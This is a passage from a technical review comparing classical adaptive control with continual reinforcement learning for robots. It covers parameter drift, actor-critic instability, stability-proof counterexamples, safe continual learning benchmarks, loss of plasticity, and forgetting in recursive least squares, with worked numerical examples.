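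Hirschowitz and Ramos then trained Warp on a physical arm to insert a peg with 2 millimetres of clearance. After 50 practice episodes, Warp succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 9 for the frozen policy and 13 for a conventional learned correction. Warp's one-trial lead over the conventional correction means little, but its median time for a successful insertion was 3.25 seconds, against 4.65.

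Once training stops, Warp is a fixed function and cannot drift. It also cannot follow further wear until someone trains it again.

### Too short to reveal drift

None of these experiments ran long enough to rule out slow drift. Annaswamy and colleagues' drone flew for ten seconds at a time. Each wind-tunnel test of Neural-Fly lasted less than a minute, with a warm-up lap and six laps of 6.28 seconds. RoboAda resets its estimates every episode, and two of its example tasks had limits of 280 and 520 steps, or about 18 and 33 chunks. In the simulations by Rohrs and colleagues, by contrast, some adaptive controllers became unstable only after several hundred seconds.

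*Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026) reports the longest physical run among these recent designs. It used reinforcement learning over 141 episodes to steer a humanoid robot's frozen policy, which had placed a screwdriver on a plate in only two of ten trials. Afterwards the robot could grasp and place the screwdriver. But each episode was a new attempt in a fresh scene, so the run provides little evidence about an arm that waits in one position all night.

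RoboAda's forgetting, prior and bounded commands should prevent the unlimited drift of the scalar gain during such a wait, and Neural-Fly's leakage should do the same for its coefficients. An engineer could check this by having an arm hold a load for several hours, without resetting its estimates, before a large movement. Repeating the test with a motor that responds too strongly would show whether the return to the original robot causes a burst.

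## Can continual weight updates destabilise a control loop?

An engineer can watch each of an adaptive layer's few parameters, but a continual learner may change millions of weights while it runs, most of which mean nothing on their own. Researchers have nevertheless described this kind of learning as adaptive control for more than thirty years. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991) presented reinforcement learning as a direct adaptive method for optimal control, because it improves the controller from experience without estimating a model of the plant. The paper distinguished optimal control, where the controller should maximise some total, such as the yield of a chemical process, from tracking, where the plant should follow a reference. Nearly all adaptive methods of the time were for tracking.

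The description is accurate, but it came with few guarantees. The proof that Sutton and colleagues cite applies to Q-learning with a table, which stores the expected future reward of each action in each state. The entries converge to their correct values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Nobody knew at the time whether this also held when a neural network, or even a linear formula, replaced the table. Bradtke described the convergence results as few and limited to systems with a finite number of states. A robot's states are continuous, and a learner whose step sizes shrink to zero eventually stops adapting. Even where the proof applies, it doesn't limit what the plant does before the table is correct.

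### An adaptive law beside an actor-critic update

Many continual learners have two parts. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* predicts the total future reward. In the simplest case, the critic's prediction is wᵀφ, as in SARSA, but with features φ that describe only the current state. A classical law that predicts a measured signal z as θᵀφ can then stand beside it:

Adaptive law: θ ← θ + g(z − θᵀφ)φ
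Critic: w ← w + αδφ, where δ = r + γwᵀφ′ − wᵀφ
Actor: ϑ ← ϑ + βδ∇log π(u)

Here r is the reward, φ′ holds the features at the next step, and ∇log π(u) is the change in the actor's weights ϑ that makes the last action u more likely. If the action turned out better than predicted, δ is positive and the actor becomes more likely to repeat it.

| Term | Classical adaptive law | Actor-critic learner |
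|---|---|---|
| Error signal | A measurement minus a prediction or reference | The reward plus the critic's next prediction, minus its current one |
| Regressor (the signal that multiplies the error) | Signals measured in the loop | Features or gradients of a network, which change with its weights |
| Step size | One rate, sometimes normalised | Separate rates for actor and critic, often rescaled for each weight |
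| Time scales | Loop, adaptation, changes in the plant | Loop, critic, actor, changes in the plant |
| Memory of past data | Usually only the current parameters | Often a buffer of stored steps |

All three rules multiply an error by another signal and add the result to a stored number. This makes them integrators, so each has the mechanism that Rohrs and colleagues blamed for drift.

The extra time scale matters because a critic can evaluate a policy only from its consequences. With a discount of 0.99 and 30 steps per second, the relevant consequences extend over roughly three seconds. If the actor changes much within that time, the critic is evaluating an outdated policy. According to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), the standard convergence proofs rest on a framework with two time scales, in which the critic learns fast enough that the policy is practically constant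 by comparison. Classical designs assume a similar separation.

### Weights that the data leave undetermined

Suppose a linear network has two weights, its input is always (1, 1) and its correct output is always 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (5.5, −4.5) both fit perfectly, but on the input (1, 0) they give 0.5 and 5.5. The data determine only the sum of the weights, so the weights can be anywhere on a line, as in Anderson's bursting example.

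Whether the weights move along that line depends on the training algorithm. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. Both inputs are 1, so both weights change equally and their difference stays constant, even if the target output is noisy. Noisy inputs, such as (1.1, 0.9), change the weights unequally. In Anderson's loop, the estimates could wander because the plant's noisy output was also an input to the adaptive law.

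Weight decay, the machine-learning form of leakage, pulls the weights along the line towards (0.5, 0.5). At 0.1 per cent per step, it halves the difference between the weights about every 700 steps, while the output for (1, 1) hardly changes. If (5.5, −4.5) was the correct pair, the network loses it without any visible error. Adam, a very common training algorithm, can also move the weights along the line, because it divides each weight's update by an average of that weight's past gradient sizes. If the second weight's past gradients were a tenth as large as the first's, an error on the input (1, 1) moves the second weight ten times as far.

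A large network always has undetermined directions. Persistent excitation requires the sum of φφᵀ over every window to have no zero eigenvalue. In a network with one output, each step of data adds at most one direction to that sum, so a million weights need at least a million steps, or more than nine hours at 30 steps per second. Successive steps in a control loop are also usually very similar, so many of them add little new information. Some directions stay undetermined whatever the data. For example, in a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass all other inputs on unchanged, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

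Such a rescaling does no immediate harm. A weight change is dangerous if it moves the weights in a direction that has no effect on the current data but a large effect on later data. *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* (2026) points out that, even with small critics, an engineer can't enforce persistent excitation in advance or generally verify it from online data. Given a model of the plant, the learner can also calculate the critic's error at states the plant has not visited. The smallest eigenvalue then shows whether these calculations determine all the critic's weights.

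### Quiet plants, exploration and hidden lags

Poor data in steady operation can make a critic recommend an unstable controller. Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe a critic that predicts the total cost of applying the input u in state x as

Q = θ₁x² + 2θ₂xu + θ₃u²

Suppose the plant is xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + uₙ, each step costs x² + u², and the current controller applies u = −0.5x. The learner models the total cost of applying u in state x, and following the current controller afterwards, as θ₁x² + 2θ₂xu + θ₃u². The action −(θ₂/θ₃)x minimises this cost, so the new gain is θ₂/θ₃. The correct parameters are (2.67, 1.67, 2.67), which give a gain of 0.625. But while u is exactly −0.5x, the data determine only θ₁ − θ₂ + 0.25θ₃, so the parameters (6.67, 5.67, 2.67) fit equally well. They give a gain of 2.125, which would make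 the loop unstable because each deviation would be −1.125 times the previous one.

Learners avoid this by exploring, which means adding random changes to their actions. These changes excite the system, as test signals do in classical adaptive control. But random changes at every step put some of that excitation at high frequencies, which are unsuitable because hidden lags have the most effect there.

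Svedlund and colleagues measured how much a hidden lag can affect learned controllers. They simulated a motor with a main time constant of 1 and a second, shorter lag. The learner received the motor's angle and speed but no information about the second lag. They compared a model-free method, which estimated Q directly, with a method that fitted a model of the plant to the data and calculated a controller from it. The table gives the shortest time in which each controller could move the output from 10 to 90 per cent of its final value while keeping the same stability margins.

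| Hidden lag | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 5.14 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 23.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 54.2 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 71.9 | 2.15 |

A lag only a hundredth as long as the main time constant made the model-free controller more than 13 times slower. One action barely changes the motor's angle within a single step, so the model-free gain is probably a ratio of two small numbers, which a small systematic error can change a lot. A more cautious setting didn't reliably help. The model-free method also became unstable at some higher penalties on control effort but was stable at others in between.

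Low-pass filtering is a fairly simple remedy for this weakness. Svedlund and Lennartson (2025), in *Robust Linear Quadratic Reinforcement Learning by Filtering*, found that the two methods performed similarly once the filters had removed fast variations from the signals. In the extended abstract *Robust Linear Quadratic Reinforcement Learning*, they add that the heavily filtered model-free version sometimes did slightly better. All these results concern the controller that learning produces for a linear plant, not whether a controller that keeps learning will drift.

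### A critic that learns from its own predictions

A classical adaptive law compares its prediction with a measurement, whereas the critic's target includes the critic's own next prediction. An error in the critic can therefore enter its target and grow with further updates.

Suppose a critic has a single weight w and predicts a value of w in state A and 2w in state B. A always leads to B, B ends the run, and there is never any reward, so the correct weight is zero. With a discount factor γ = 0.99 and a learning rate α = 0.1, each update from A changes w by 0.1 × (0.99 × 2w − w), an increase of 9.8 per cent, and each update from B multiplies w by 0.6. The weight goes to zero if training uses both states equally often, but grows without limit if it uses A at least six times as often as B, even though the example has no noise, disturbance or hidden lag. A real run reaches B after every A, but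 a buffer of stored steps can supply them in other proportions. Because the actor follows the critic's predictions, the physical loop may fail after the critic's weight diverges.

A *target network* is a copy of the critic that supplies the next prediction and changes only slowly. If training uses only state A and the copy changes once every 32 updates, w roughly doubles in that time instead of growing twentyfold. The copy slows the divergence but does not stop it. Target networks have no exact classical counterpart, since a measured target needs no such protection, but they work by separating time scales. Svedlund and colleagues describe two further precautions in the actor-critic algorithms TD3 and SAC. Both algorithms train two critics and use the more pessimistic one, and both randomise the next action in the target.

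*Replay buffers*, which mix stored steps into later training, have a closer counterpart in adaptive control called concurrent learning. There the adaptive law also uses stored data, so an earlier period with more excitation can determine parameters that the present quiet period can't. *HJB-based online safety-embedded critic learning for uncertain systems with self-triggered mechanism* (2025) uses this idea, together with additional sampled states, to relax the excitation condition. However, stored data can be wrong if the plant has since changed.

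PPO's training objective gives no added benefit for changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update, typically about 20 per cent. This resembles normalisation more than projection, because it restrains the change in each update but not the total change over many updates. Fifty successive increases of 20 per cent could still make a rare action about 9,000 times as likely.

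Adam adds a risk that resembles bursting, because it divides a fast average of recent gradients by a slow average of their size. If the gradients suddenly become large after a quiet period, the slow average is still small, and an update can reach about 6.6 times its normal size with the usual settings. Averaging both at the same speed would remove this excess.

The reward can also be misleading. In tracking, the error is small only when the plant is close to its reference, but a reward often combines several goals. Svedlund and colleagues warn that weighting these goals badly can produce unsafe behaviour that scores well and is hard to distinguish from the uneven behaviour that is normal during learning.

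Even a reward based on squared error can make an unstable loop optimal. For the plant yₙ₊₁ = 1.2yₙ + uₙ, let the cost at each step be yₙ² + 30uₙ², with a discount factor of 0.6. The controller with the lowest total discounted cost is about uₙ = −0.10yₙ, so deviations still grow by about 10 per cent per step. A learner can therefore find the optimal controller and still fail to stabilise the plant, because the cost penalises control heavily and the discount gives later costs little weight. A discount factor closer to 1 makes this less likely.

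### A counterexample to a family of stability proofs

Some designers have tried to prove that the loop stays stable while an actor-critic learns. One family of designs, which includes an algorithm by Vamvoudakis, Miranda and Hespanha, adds a "robustifying" term to the actor's output to compensate for the networks' errors. The proofs use the value function, the lowest achievable total cost from each state, as a Lyapunov function. *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning* (2021) identifies a flaw in this argument and gives a counterexample to the control scheme itself.

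The difficulty arises even with the plant dx/dt = −x + u, which is stable without control. Suppose the robustifying term is −Kx²/(1 + x²). This term is never positive, so it pushes a positive x towards zero and a negative x away from it. With K = 5, the plant still returns to zero from −0.1, but from −0.3 it moves to about −4.8 and stays there. With V = x², the term adds −2Kx³/(1 + x²) to dV/dt, which is positive for every negative x. Raising K to cover larger network errors shrinks the range of negative starting values from which the plant returns to zero. In general, the right sign for the term depends on the slope of the true value function, which the critic has yet to learn.

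The 2021 note concludes that the problem cannot be fixed without substantially rethinking the approach. It does prove that the critic's weights converge if something else has already stabilised the plant. Pavel Osinenko, a co-author, has done the most direct follow-up work, on several alternatives.

*Adaptive dynamic programming using Lyapunov function constraints* (Göhrt, Osinenko and Streif, 2026) starts from a Lyapunov function that the engineer already knows. The actor may choose any input that makes this function fall fast enough, and the critic affects only the choice among those inputs. The plant therefore approaches its target even if the critic is wrong, and the proof needs persistent excitation only to show that the critic's weights converge. But the engineer must know the plant's equations and already have a stabilising controller. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (2024) doesn't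 require the equations but still requires the stabilising controller.

*Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (Osinenko, 2026) instead uses the equations without a stabilising controller. The critic V(x, θ) serves as the Lyapunov function, which depends on the weights as well as the plant. At every moment, an optimiser searches for a weight change that keeps the weights within fixed bounds and makes V fall.

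A weight change that makes V fall may not exist. Osinenko's example is the plant dx/dt = x + u with V = θx², u = −2θx and θ between 0.1 and 1. A constant θ of 0.75 stabilises the plant. At θ = 0.1, the plant's motion raises V at a rate of 0.16x². Only lowering θ could offset this, but θ is already at its minimum. The learner would have to raise θ to stabilise the plant, but its update rule doesn't allow this because V would rise faster. In simulation, the method balanced a cart and pole from all 600 sampled starting states while adapting 101 parameters. The simulation did not include actuator lag, measurement noise or model error, the conditions that caused most of the classical failures.

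### Learning after damage

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) tested learners whose plant changed abruptly. A simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, lost or regained a leg every million steps. It earned reward for running fast but incurred a safety cost whenever it exceeded 3.2 metres per second. The learners were told of each change, which makes the task easier than handling an unexpected fault. The table gives averages over five runs for some methods.

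| Method | Final reward | Total safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 |
| PPO with a penalty for changing important weights (EWC) | 2,037 | 6,423 |
| PPO with a replay buffer | 505 | 667 |
| CPO, which limits the expected safety cost of each update | 1,536 | 496 |
| Safe EWC, which also subtracts the safety cost from the reward | 1,631 | 393 |

EWC pulls each weight towards its value after an earlier task, with a strength that depends on the weight's estimated importance. Mathematically, this is leakage towards a chosen point, at a different rate for each weight. EWC alone preserved fast running more than safe running. Safe EWC's advantage over CPO on the half-cheetah is small compared with the variation between runs. The advantage was clearer on a four-legged robot, where Safe EWC's cost of 312 was less than half that of the next best method. The low cost with the replay buffer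 is mostly a side effect of poor learning, since a robot that runs slowly rarely exceeds the speed limit.

In another test, a robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. When the task changed from the faucet to the button, CPO's safety cost jumped, although the rule about the mug was the same. It jumped again when the button task returned later. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, compared with 85 per cent for CPO.

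PPO-Lag, which adjusts the weight of a safety penalty during training, succeeded only 12 per cent of the time. Wind-up may be the cause, because the penalty's weight rises while the safety cost stays above its limit, and a mug that has fallen over keeps adding to that cost. The results don't show whether wind-up was the cause, but a record of the penalty's weight during training could.

### Learning on physical robots

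Learning directly on hardware now works for a range of tasks. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes DayDreamer, which learned on four physical robots without a simulator. DayDreamer learns a model of its surroundings and uses that model to generate many imagined steps from each real one. After its initial training, one robot adapted to new disturbances within ten minutes. Another method in the survey reached 100 per cent success on dexterous tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of physical training. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes LiReN, a navigation system that keeps improving through online reinforcement learning. To reduce physical risk, some designs restrict each update or have a person or another robot supervise the learner. Others move the learning into a quick simulation of the robot's current surroundings.

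*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent record of long unattended learning. The robot watches a screen through a camera and plays video games with an ordinary joystick. It learned six games from scratch, with four or five 5.5-hour runs per game, about 145 hours in total. It improved on every game without human intervention. The learner has a replay buffer and a target network that it refreshes about once a second. A quarter of each training batch comes from the most recent steps, which limits the influence of outdated data.

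Continued learning also helped policies adjust to a new robot. After six hours of training, Javed and colleagues moved the learned policies to a second robot of the same design, and all six did worse. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but narrowly missed the ball. Performance improved in the two games where they let learning continue on the second robot.

The closest thing to a classical failure occurred in the conventional controllers that move the joystick. Javed and colleagues had given them a strong integral term to smooth the movements. When a motor couldn't reach its target position quickly, the accumulated error drove the current so high that someone had to restart the motor. A simple safety rule solved the problem. Whenever the current exceeded 1.2 amperes, the rule made the motor's present position its new target and briefly switched off the torque.

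These experiments are good evidence that a network can learn for hours on real hardware without its value estimates diverging. They are weaker evidence about the stability of a control loop, because the learner only chooses among 18 preset joystick commands and cannot change the motor gains. A learner that sets motor torques directly could make the robot oscillate. Each run also began with a new network, so no network had been learning for more than about six hours when its game or robot changed.

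## Why do continually trained networks stop learning, or forget?

The game-playing networks that Javed and colleagues trained could still learn after six hours, since they improved in two games after moving to a second robot. But a controller that keeps training for months may become worse at learning from new data, even if its weights stay bounded and the loop stays stable. Researchers call this decline *loss of plasticity*. New training can also overwrite skills that the controller will need again, which is called *forgetting*.

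### Two failures that can occur separately

To measure plasticity, a researcher can copy the network, give the copy a new task and train it for a fixed number of updates. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, define plasticity as the share of the starting loss that this training removes:

plasticity = (L₀ − L_T) / L₀

Here L₀ is the loss before training and L_T is the loss after T updates. If a new network's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its plasticity is 0.8. If an old network's loss falls only from 0.5 to 0.4 after the same number of updates, its plasticity is 0.2. Bordne and Biedenkapp create the new task by adding random offsets between −1 and 1 to the network's current outputs, then train the copy to produce these shifted outputs. Networks of different ages therefore start from about the same loss, which makes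 the measurements comparable.

Sometimes no network of the given design could remove all of the loss, so Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026) count only the removable part in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*. If 0.1 of the loss is unavoidable, the new network in the example scores 1 and the old one scores 0.25.

*Mathematics of Continual Learning* (Peng and Vidal, 2025) measures forgetting as the average increase in squared error on earlier tasks, counted from just after the network learned each one. Suppose a model with a single weight w predicts wx for an input x. The first task has the input 2 and the answer 4, so the model learns w = 2. The second has the input 1 and the answer 1, and training on it alone moves w to 1. The squared error on the first task rises from 0 to 4. The model has forgotten the first task but learned the second perfectly, so its plasticity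 is intact.

However, protecting old skills can leave a network less able to learn new ones. Gradient projection removes the part of each update that would change the outputs on earlier tasks. In a linear model with two weights, a task with the input (1, 0) fixes the first weight and a task with the input (0, 1) fixes the second, which leaves nothing to adjust for a third task. Peng and Vidal point out that the same often happens in deep networks after enough tasks. Approximate versions leave some room for learning but lose the guarantee against forgetting.

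### A walking robot on changing ground

Psychologists described loss of plasticity in neural networks around the turn of the century, but it became widely known through *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. The study trained networks on long sequences of equally difficult tasks, so that a drop in performance meant the networks were learning less well. In one test, each task was to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs. The networks classified up to 88 per cent of images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse.

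Another test used PPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, to train a simulated ant-like robot with motors at eight joints to walk forwards. The friction between its feet and the floor changed every two million steps. The robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. By the end, most units in the network had become inactive, and the weights had kept growing.

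Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, prevented much of the decline, but on the constant floor it kept the weights too small for the robot to settle into good behaviour. Dohare and colleagues did better by combining slight weight decay with *continual backpropagation*. With this combination, the robot on the constant floor kept improving for all 50 million steps. Continual backpropagation scores each unit by the size of its output times the size of its outgoing weights, and occasionally replaces the lowest-scoring unit with a new random one. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't affect the output until training changes them. In one image experiment, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

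### How learning becomes slow

A network can stop learning when its units become inactive. Suppose a large update leaves a ReLU unit computing max(0, x − 5), while x never exceeds 1. The unit always outputs zero, and small changes to its weights don't affect the loss. Its gradient is therefore zero, so gradient descent cannot reactivate it unless its inputs change. A unit that is always active causes a milder problem, because it acts as a linear function and adds no flexibility.

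In networks with normalisation layers, learning slows as weights grow, because only the direction of a unit's weight vector matters and each update turns a longer vector less. A step of 0.1 perpendicular to a vector of length 1 turns it by about 6 degrees. For a vector of length 10, the gradient is a tenth as large, so the step is only 0.01 and turns the vector by about 0.06 degrees. In other networks, large weights can increase the curvature of the loss so much that an ordinary step overshoots.

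A fall in *rank* means that the network has fewer independent ways to change its outputs. If 100 units all respond alike, they offer the next layer no more information than one unit would. Rosseau and colleagues express this through the effect of one gradient step on the outputs:

Δf = −ηKg,  K = JJᵀ

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, η is the learning rate, and J contains the effect of each weight on each output. Suppose the loss is half the squared error and K has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01. With η = 1, one step removes an error in the first eigenvalue's direction, but 37 per cent of an error in the second remains after 100 steps. A much higher learning rate would not help, because errors in the first direction grow when η exceeds 2. If an eigenvalue is zero, gradient descent cannot correct errors in that direction.

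This resembles persistent excitation. If φ holds the gradients of one output, the classical matrix Σφφᵀ equals JᵀJ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as JJᵀ. Learning can therefore slow for the same mathematical reason when a plant's signals vary too little or when a network has degraded, but more varied signals may not restore the network's ability to learn. Rosseau and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from the algebra.

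Rosseau and colleagues' remedy is to keep each layer close to an *isometry*, a map that preserves lengths. If each of ten layers doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another, the whole network stretches the first direction about a thousandfold and shrinks the second by the same factor. For each layer, they add the penalty Σ(σᵢ² − 1)², where the σᵢ are the layer's singular values, the factors by which its weights stretch different directions. The penalty acts on the weights directly, so it can also change the weights of an inactive unit that gets no gradient from the task. Their training algorithm, AdamO, applies the penalty separately from Adam's usual update and adds only a few per cent to the training time.

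In the paper's longest reinforcement-learning test, one network cycled through four small video games 20 times over 1.2 billion steps, with its input channels shuffled at every switch. Ordinary PPO gradually lost its ability to learn, while PPO with AdamO performed consistently throughout. On three sequences of image tasks, two of them 1,000 tasks long, AdamO matched or beat the other methods. None of these tests involved a physical plant.

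The fourth cause, a shrinking gradient, comes from the data rather than the condition of the network. In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that stores all its past experience in a replay buffer and has just minimised the average loss over it, so the gradient on the old data is zero. When experience from episode k arrives, it makes up 1/k of the buffer. The gradient over the whole buffer is therefore only 1/k of the gradient on the new data alone, or a ten-thousandth by episode 10,000.

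The full formula has a second term because the critic's targets also change as it learns. This term disappears only at the last step of an episode, where there is no next prediction, so elsewhere the total gradient need not shrink as 1/k. Practical buffers usually discard their oldest data once full, which stops the new data's share from falling further.

Wu and colleagues counter the effect by sampling recent data more often. The sampling weight of a stored step falls linearly with its age until it reaches a fixed minimum. Across simulated robots and video games, this improved scores by 13.7 to 30.1 per cent. On a simulated humanoid runner, the gain was largest when the learner made five updates per step instead of one or two. Sampling old data more often reduced both the gradients and the score, as the theory predicts.

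### Explanations that conflict

PPO discards its data after each round of updates and has no growing buffer, so the 1/k argument cannot explain the walking robot's failure. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the gradients in PPO become too large, which is nearly the reverse of the 1/k argument.

PPO usually draws each action u from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and a mean μ that the network calculates. The gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to the mean is (u − μ)/σ². Since u − μ is typically about σ, the gradient's size is about 1/σ. Grieco and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that as σ shrinks, the gradient of PPO's objective grows at least as fast as 1/σ and its sharpest curvature at least as fast as 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient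 grows tenfold and the largest stable learning rate falls a hundredfold. The curvature also becomes concentrated in fewer directions, meaning its rank falls.

They then repeated the changing-friction test with 100 runs per method and recorded σ. Under standard PPO, σ collapsed together with the reward, but it stayed higher with weight decay and continual backpropagation. To separate the effects, they ran PPO without weight decay but forced σ to follow the values recorded in the runs with weight decay. This version did as well as PPO with weight decay. When they removed the randomness from the final policies, continual backpropagation scored about 20 per cent below both, which contradicts the ranking in the *Nature* study.

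This is strong evidence that weight decay helped the walking robot mainly by preserving randomness. That does not explain the photograph test, which has no random actions. Even for the robot, the sharper curvature is only part of the explanation. When Grieco and colleagues let σ fall but reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ², the collapse disappeared, but the reward stayed slightly above 2,000 while other methods reached about 4,000.

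In a further test, researchers locked the base joint of a simulated robot arm after initial training. Resetting σ to its original value let the policy learn the altered task within 100 training rounds, well before policies that kept their reduced σ. The researchers then ran the policies on a physical arm with 50 target positions. The policy with the reset scored 0.045 on a combined measure of position and orientation, and the others scored about −0.01. All the learning took place in simulation, and the physical test included only one policy per method.

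Bordne and Biedenkapp trained the actor-critic method SAC on three simulated robots and added noise to the observations. On a four-legged runner, more noise led to a greater loss of plasticity, and most runs that failed to learn had lost nearly all their plasticity. On an easier two-legged runner, noise kept the networks more plastic, but the more plastic networks did slightly worse at the task. So a high plasticity score doesn't guarantee good control. In the hardest setting, the critic's predictions diverged, so instability came before any gradual loss of plasticity.

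The evidence on remedies is just as mixed. Dohare and colleagues found that Adam and normalisation made loss of plasticity worse, but Bordne and Biedenkapp found that layer normalisation improved results on the two harder robots. Even so, combining layer normalisation with periodic resets was worse than using resets alone at every level of observation noise. *SingularClip* (2026) lists more proposed causes, including a loss of useful curvature and "churn", in which training on some data changes the network's outputs on other inputs.

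*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) notes that researchers have found counterexamples to every proposed indicator of plasticity loss, and calls its precise cause unknown. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) describes overlapping failures instead of a single mechanism. The conflicting results fit that view better than any one explanation, since each explanation holds for only some algorithms.

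### Least squares can stop adapting too

Adaptive laws are notorious for moving their parameters too much, so loss of plasticity might seem to have no classical counterpart. One of the oldest estimation methods shows otherwise. *Recursive least squares* finds the parameters that minimise the sum of squared errors over all data so far. For a single constant θ with measurements y, the estimate is the average, which the method updates by

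θ ← θ + (y − θ)/n

where n is the number of samples. The factor 1/n is the gain. After 1,000 samples at 1, the estimate is 1. If the true value then changes to 2, the next sample moves the estimate by only 0.001. After 1,000 samples at 2, the estimate has reached 1.5, and it takes 9,000 to reach 1.9.

If the true value were constant, averaging would be the best way to suppress noise. *On Approximate Dynamic Programming with Multivariate Splines for Adaptive Control* (2016) explains more generally that weighting all data equally drives the matrix P, which sets the gain, to zero, so the method cannot follow a plant that changes.

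The usual remedy is a *forgetting factor* λ, slightly below 1, which multiplies the weight of all old data at each step. Other options are to keep only recent samples or to reset the gain. The table compares them after 1,000 samples at 1:

| Method | Change in the estimate after the first sample at 2 | Samples at 2 needed to reach 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.001 | 9,000 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.99 | 0.01 | 230 |
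| Only the last 100 samples | 0.01 | 90 |
| Gain matrix P reset to 1 | 0.5 | 9 |

The second column also shows that faster adaptation makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. If the true value has not changed but noise puts the first sample off by 1, the estimate moves by the same amount.

Forgetting causes another problem when the plant is quiet. Suppose the measurement is θφ plus noise, where φ is a signal in the loop. With λ = 0.99 and φ = 1, P settles at 0.01. If φ then falls to zero, old data keep losing weight while new measurements carry no information about θ, so P grows by about 1 per cent per step and reaches about 232 after 1,000 steps. If φ then rises to 0.1 and noise causes an error of 0.1, the estimate jumps by 0.7. With the original P, it would have moved by only 0.0001. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) describes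 this "windup" as a risk of forgetting without persistent excitation. In a control loop, such a jump could start a burst. Directional forgetting reduces the risk by discarding old information only where new information replaces it.

An engineer therefore has to choose between an estimator that stops adapting and one that can become too sensitive when the plant is quiet. The choice is similar for networks, but the details differ.

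### How far the comparison goes

The two fields share an origin. Peng and Vidal trace continual learning to a one-layer network that Widrow and Hoff proposed in 1960, whose learning rule was designed to disturb earlier responses as little as possible. Widrow later turned to adaptive filtering, which applies such rules to signals. Peng and Vidal use this connection mainly to study forgetting. They show, for example, that least squares averages the solutions to conflicting tasks. For the two tasks with best weights of 2 and 1, it gives a weight of 1.8, which solves neither.

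The 1/k gradient is the closest match to the shrinking gain of least squares. In both cases, each new observation is combined with k − 1 old ones, and giving recent data more weight restores adaptation. This comparison is an inference from the formulas, since Wu and colleagues do not rely on least squares in their argument. The comparison fails once the old data are gone. Least squares then learns as fast as a new estimator, but a network may still have inactive units and badly conditioned layers. *Joint encoding of "what" and "when" predictions through error-modulated plasticity* (2025) offers some evidence from a spiking network trained by recursive least squares. A forgetting factor made the network respond faster in the short term, but its weights still collapsed into a less varied arrangement.

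This difference arises because a standard adaptive law multiplies its parameters θ by signals φ that do not depend directly on θ. The same error and signal therefore produce the same correction, however far θ has moved. In a network, the gradients that replace φ depend on the weights, so past learning can impair the network's ability to learn.

Resets also do different things in the two fields, though they look alike. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) describes *covariance resetting*, which returns P to a chosen value when some criterion is met. This leaves the estimate unchanged, so a controller that uses it behaves as before until new data arrive. A full network reset replaces the weights and erases the controller's skills. No source here compares the two. The reset of σ in the robot-arm test is closer to covariance resetting, because it kept the learned average action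 and restored only the variation around it. However, a larger σ also makes the actions more random, while a larger P does not change them directly.

Maheshwari and colleagues avoid the loss of skill by training two networks. One controls the robot while the other learns from the data this produces. At fixed intervals the networks swap roles, and the one that has just stopped controlling the robot restarts from random weights. In simulation, the area under the learning curve was about 38 per cent larger than for SAC without resets and 12 per cent larger than with ordinary resets. The method also avoided the sharp performance drops that ordinary resets cause. Avoiding these drops would matter a great deal on a physical machine, where an untrained network could make the control loop unstable within seconds.

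Weight decay has the same form as leakage, but it also helps preserve a network's ability to learn. Rosseau and colleagues argue that a layer's singular values should be near one to preserve this ability, so zero is the wrong target. Maheshwari and colleagues warn that pulling weights towards zero sometimes worsens the fall in rank. Some methods pull the weights towards their initial values instead.

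Classical adaptive controllers can also forget. A controller with one set of parameters loses its old settings when the plant changes, and must find them again if the plant changes back. Multiple-model adaptive control avoids this by keeping several models. Lillo and Cheney similarly keep several policies, although they do not present their method as adaptive control. For each task, they store roughly 256 competent policies that behave differently. When a new or familiar task arrives, they briefly test a varied selection and continue training the most promising one. In small simulated grid worlds, this recovered old skills faster than methods that preserve a single policy. The stored policies also provide fresh starting points if the current network has become hard to train.

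### A failure that may show only when the plant changes

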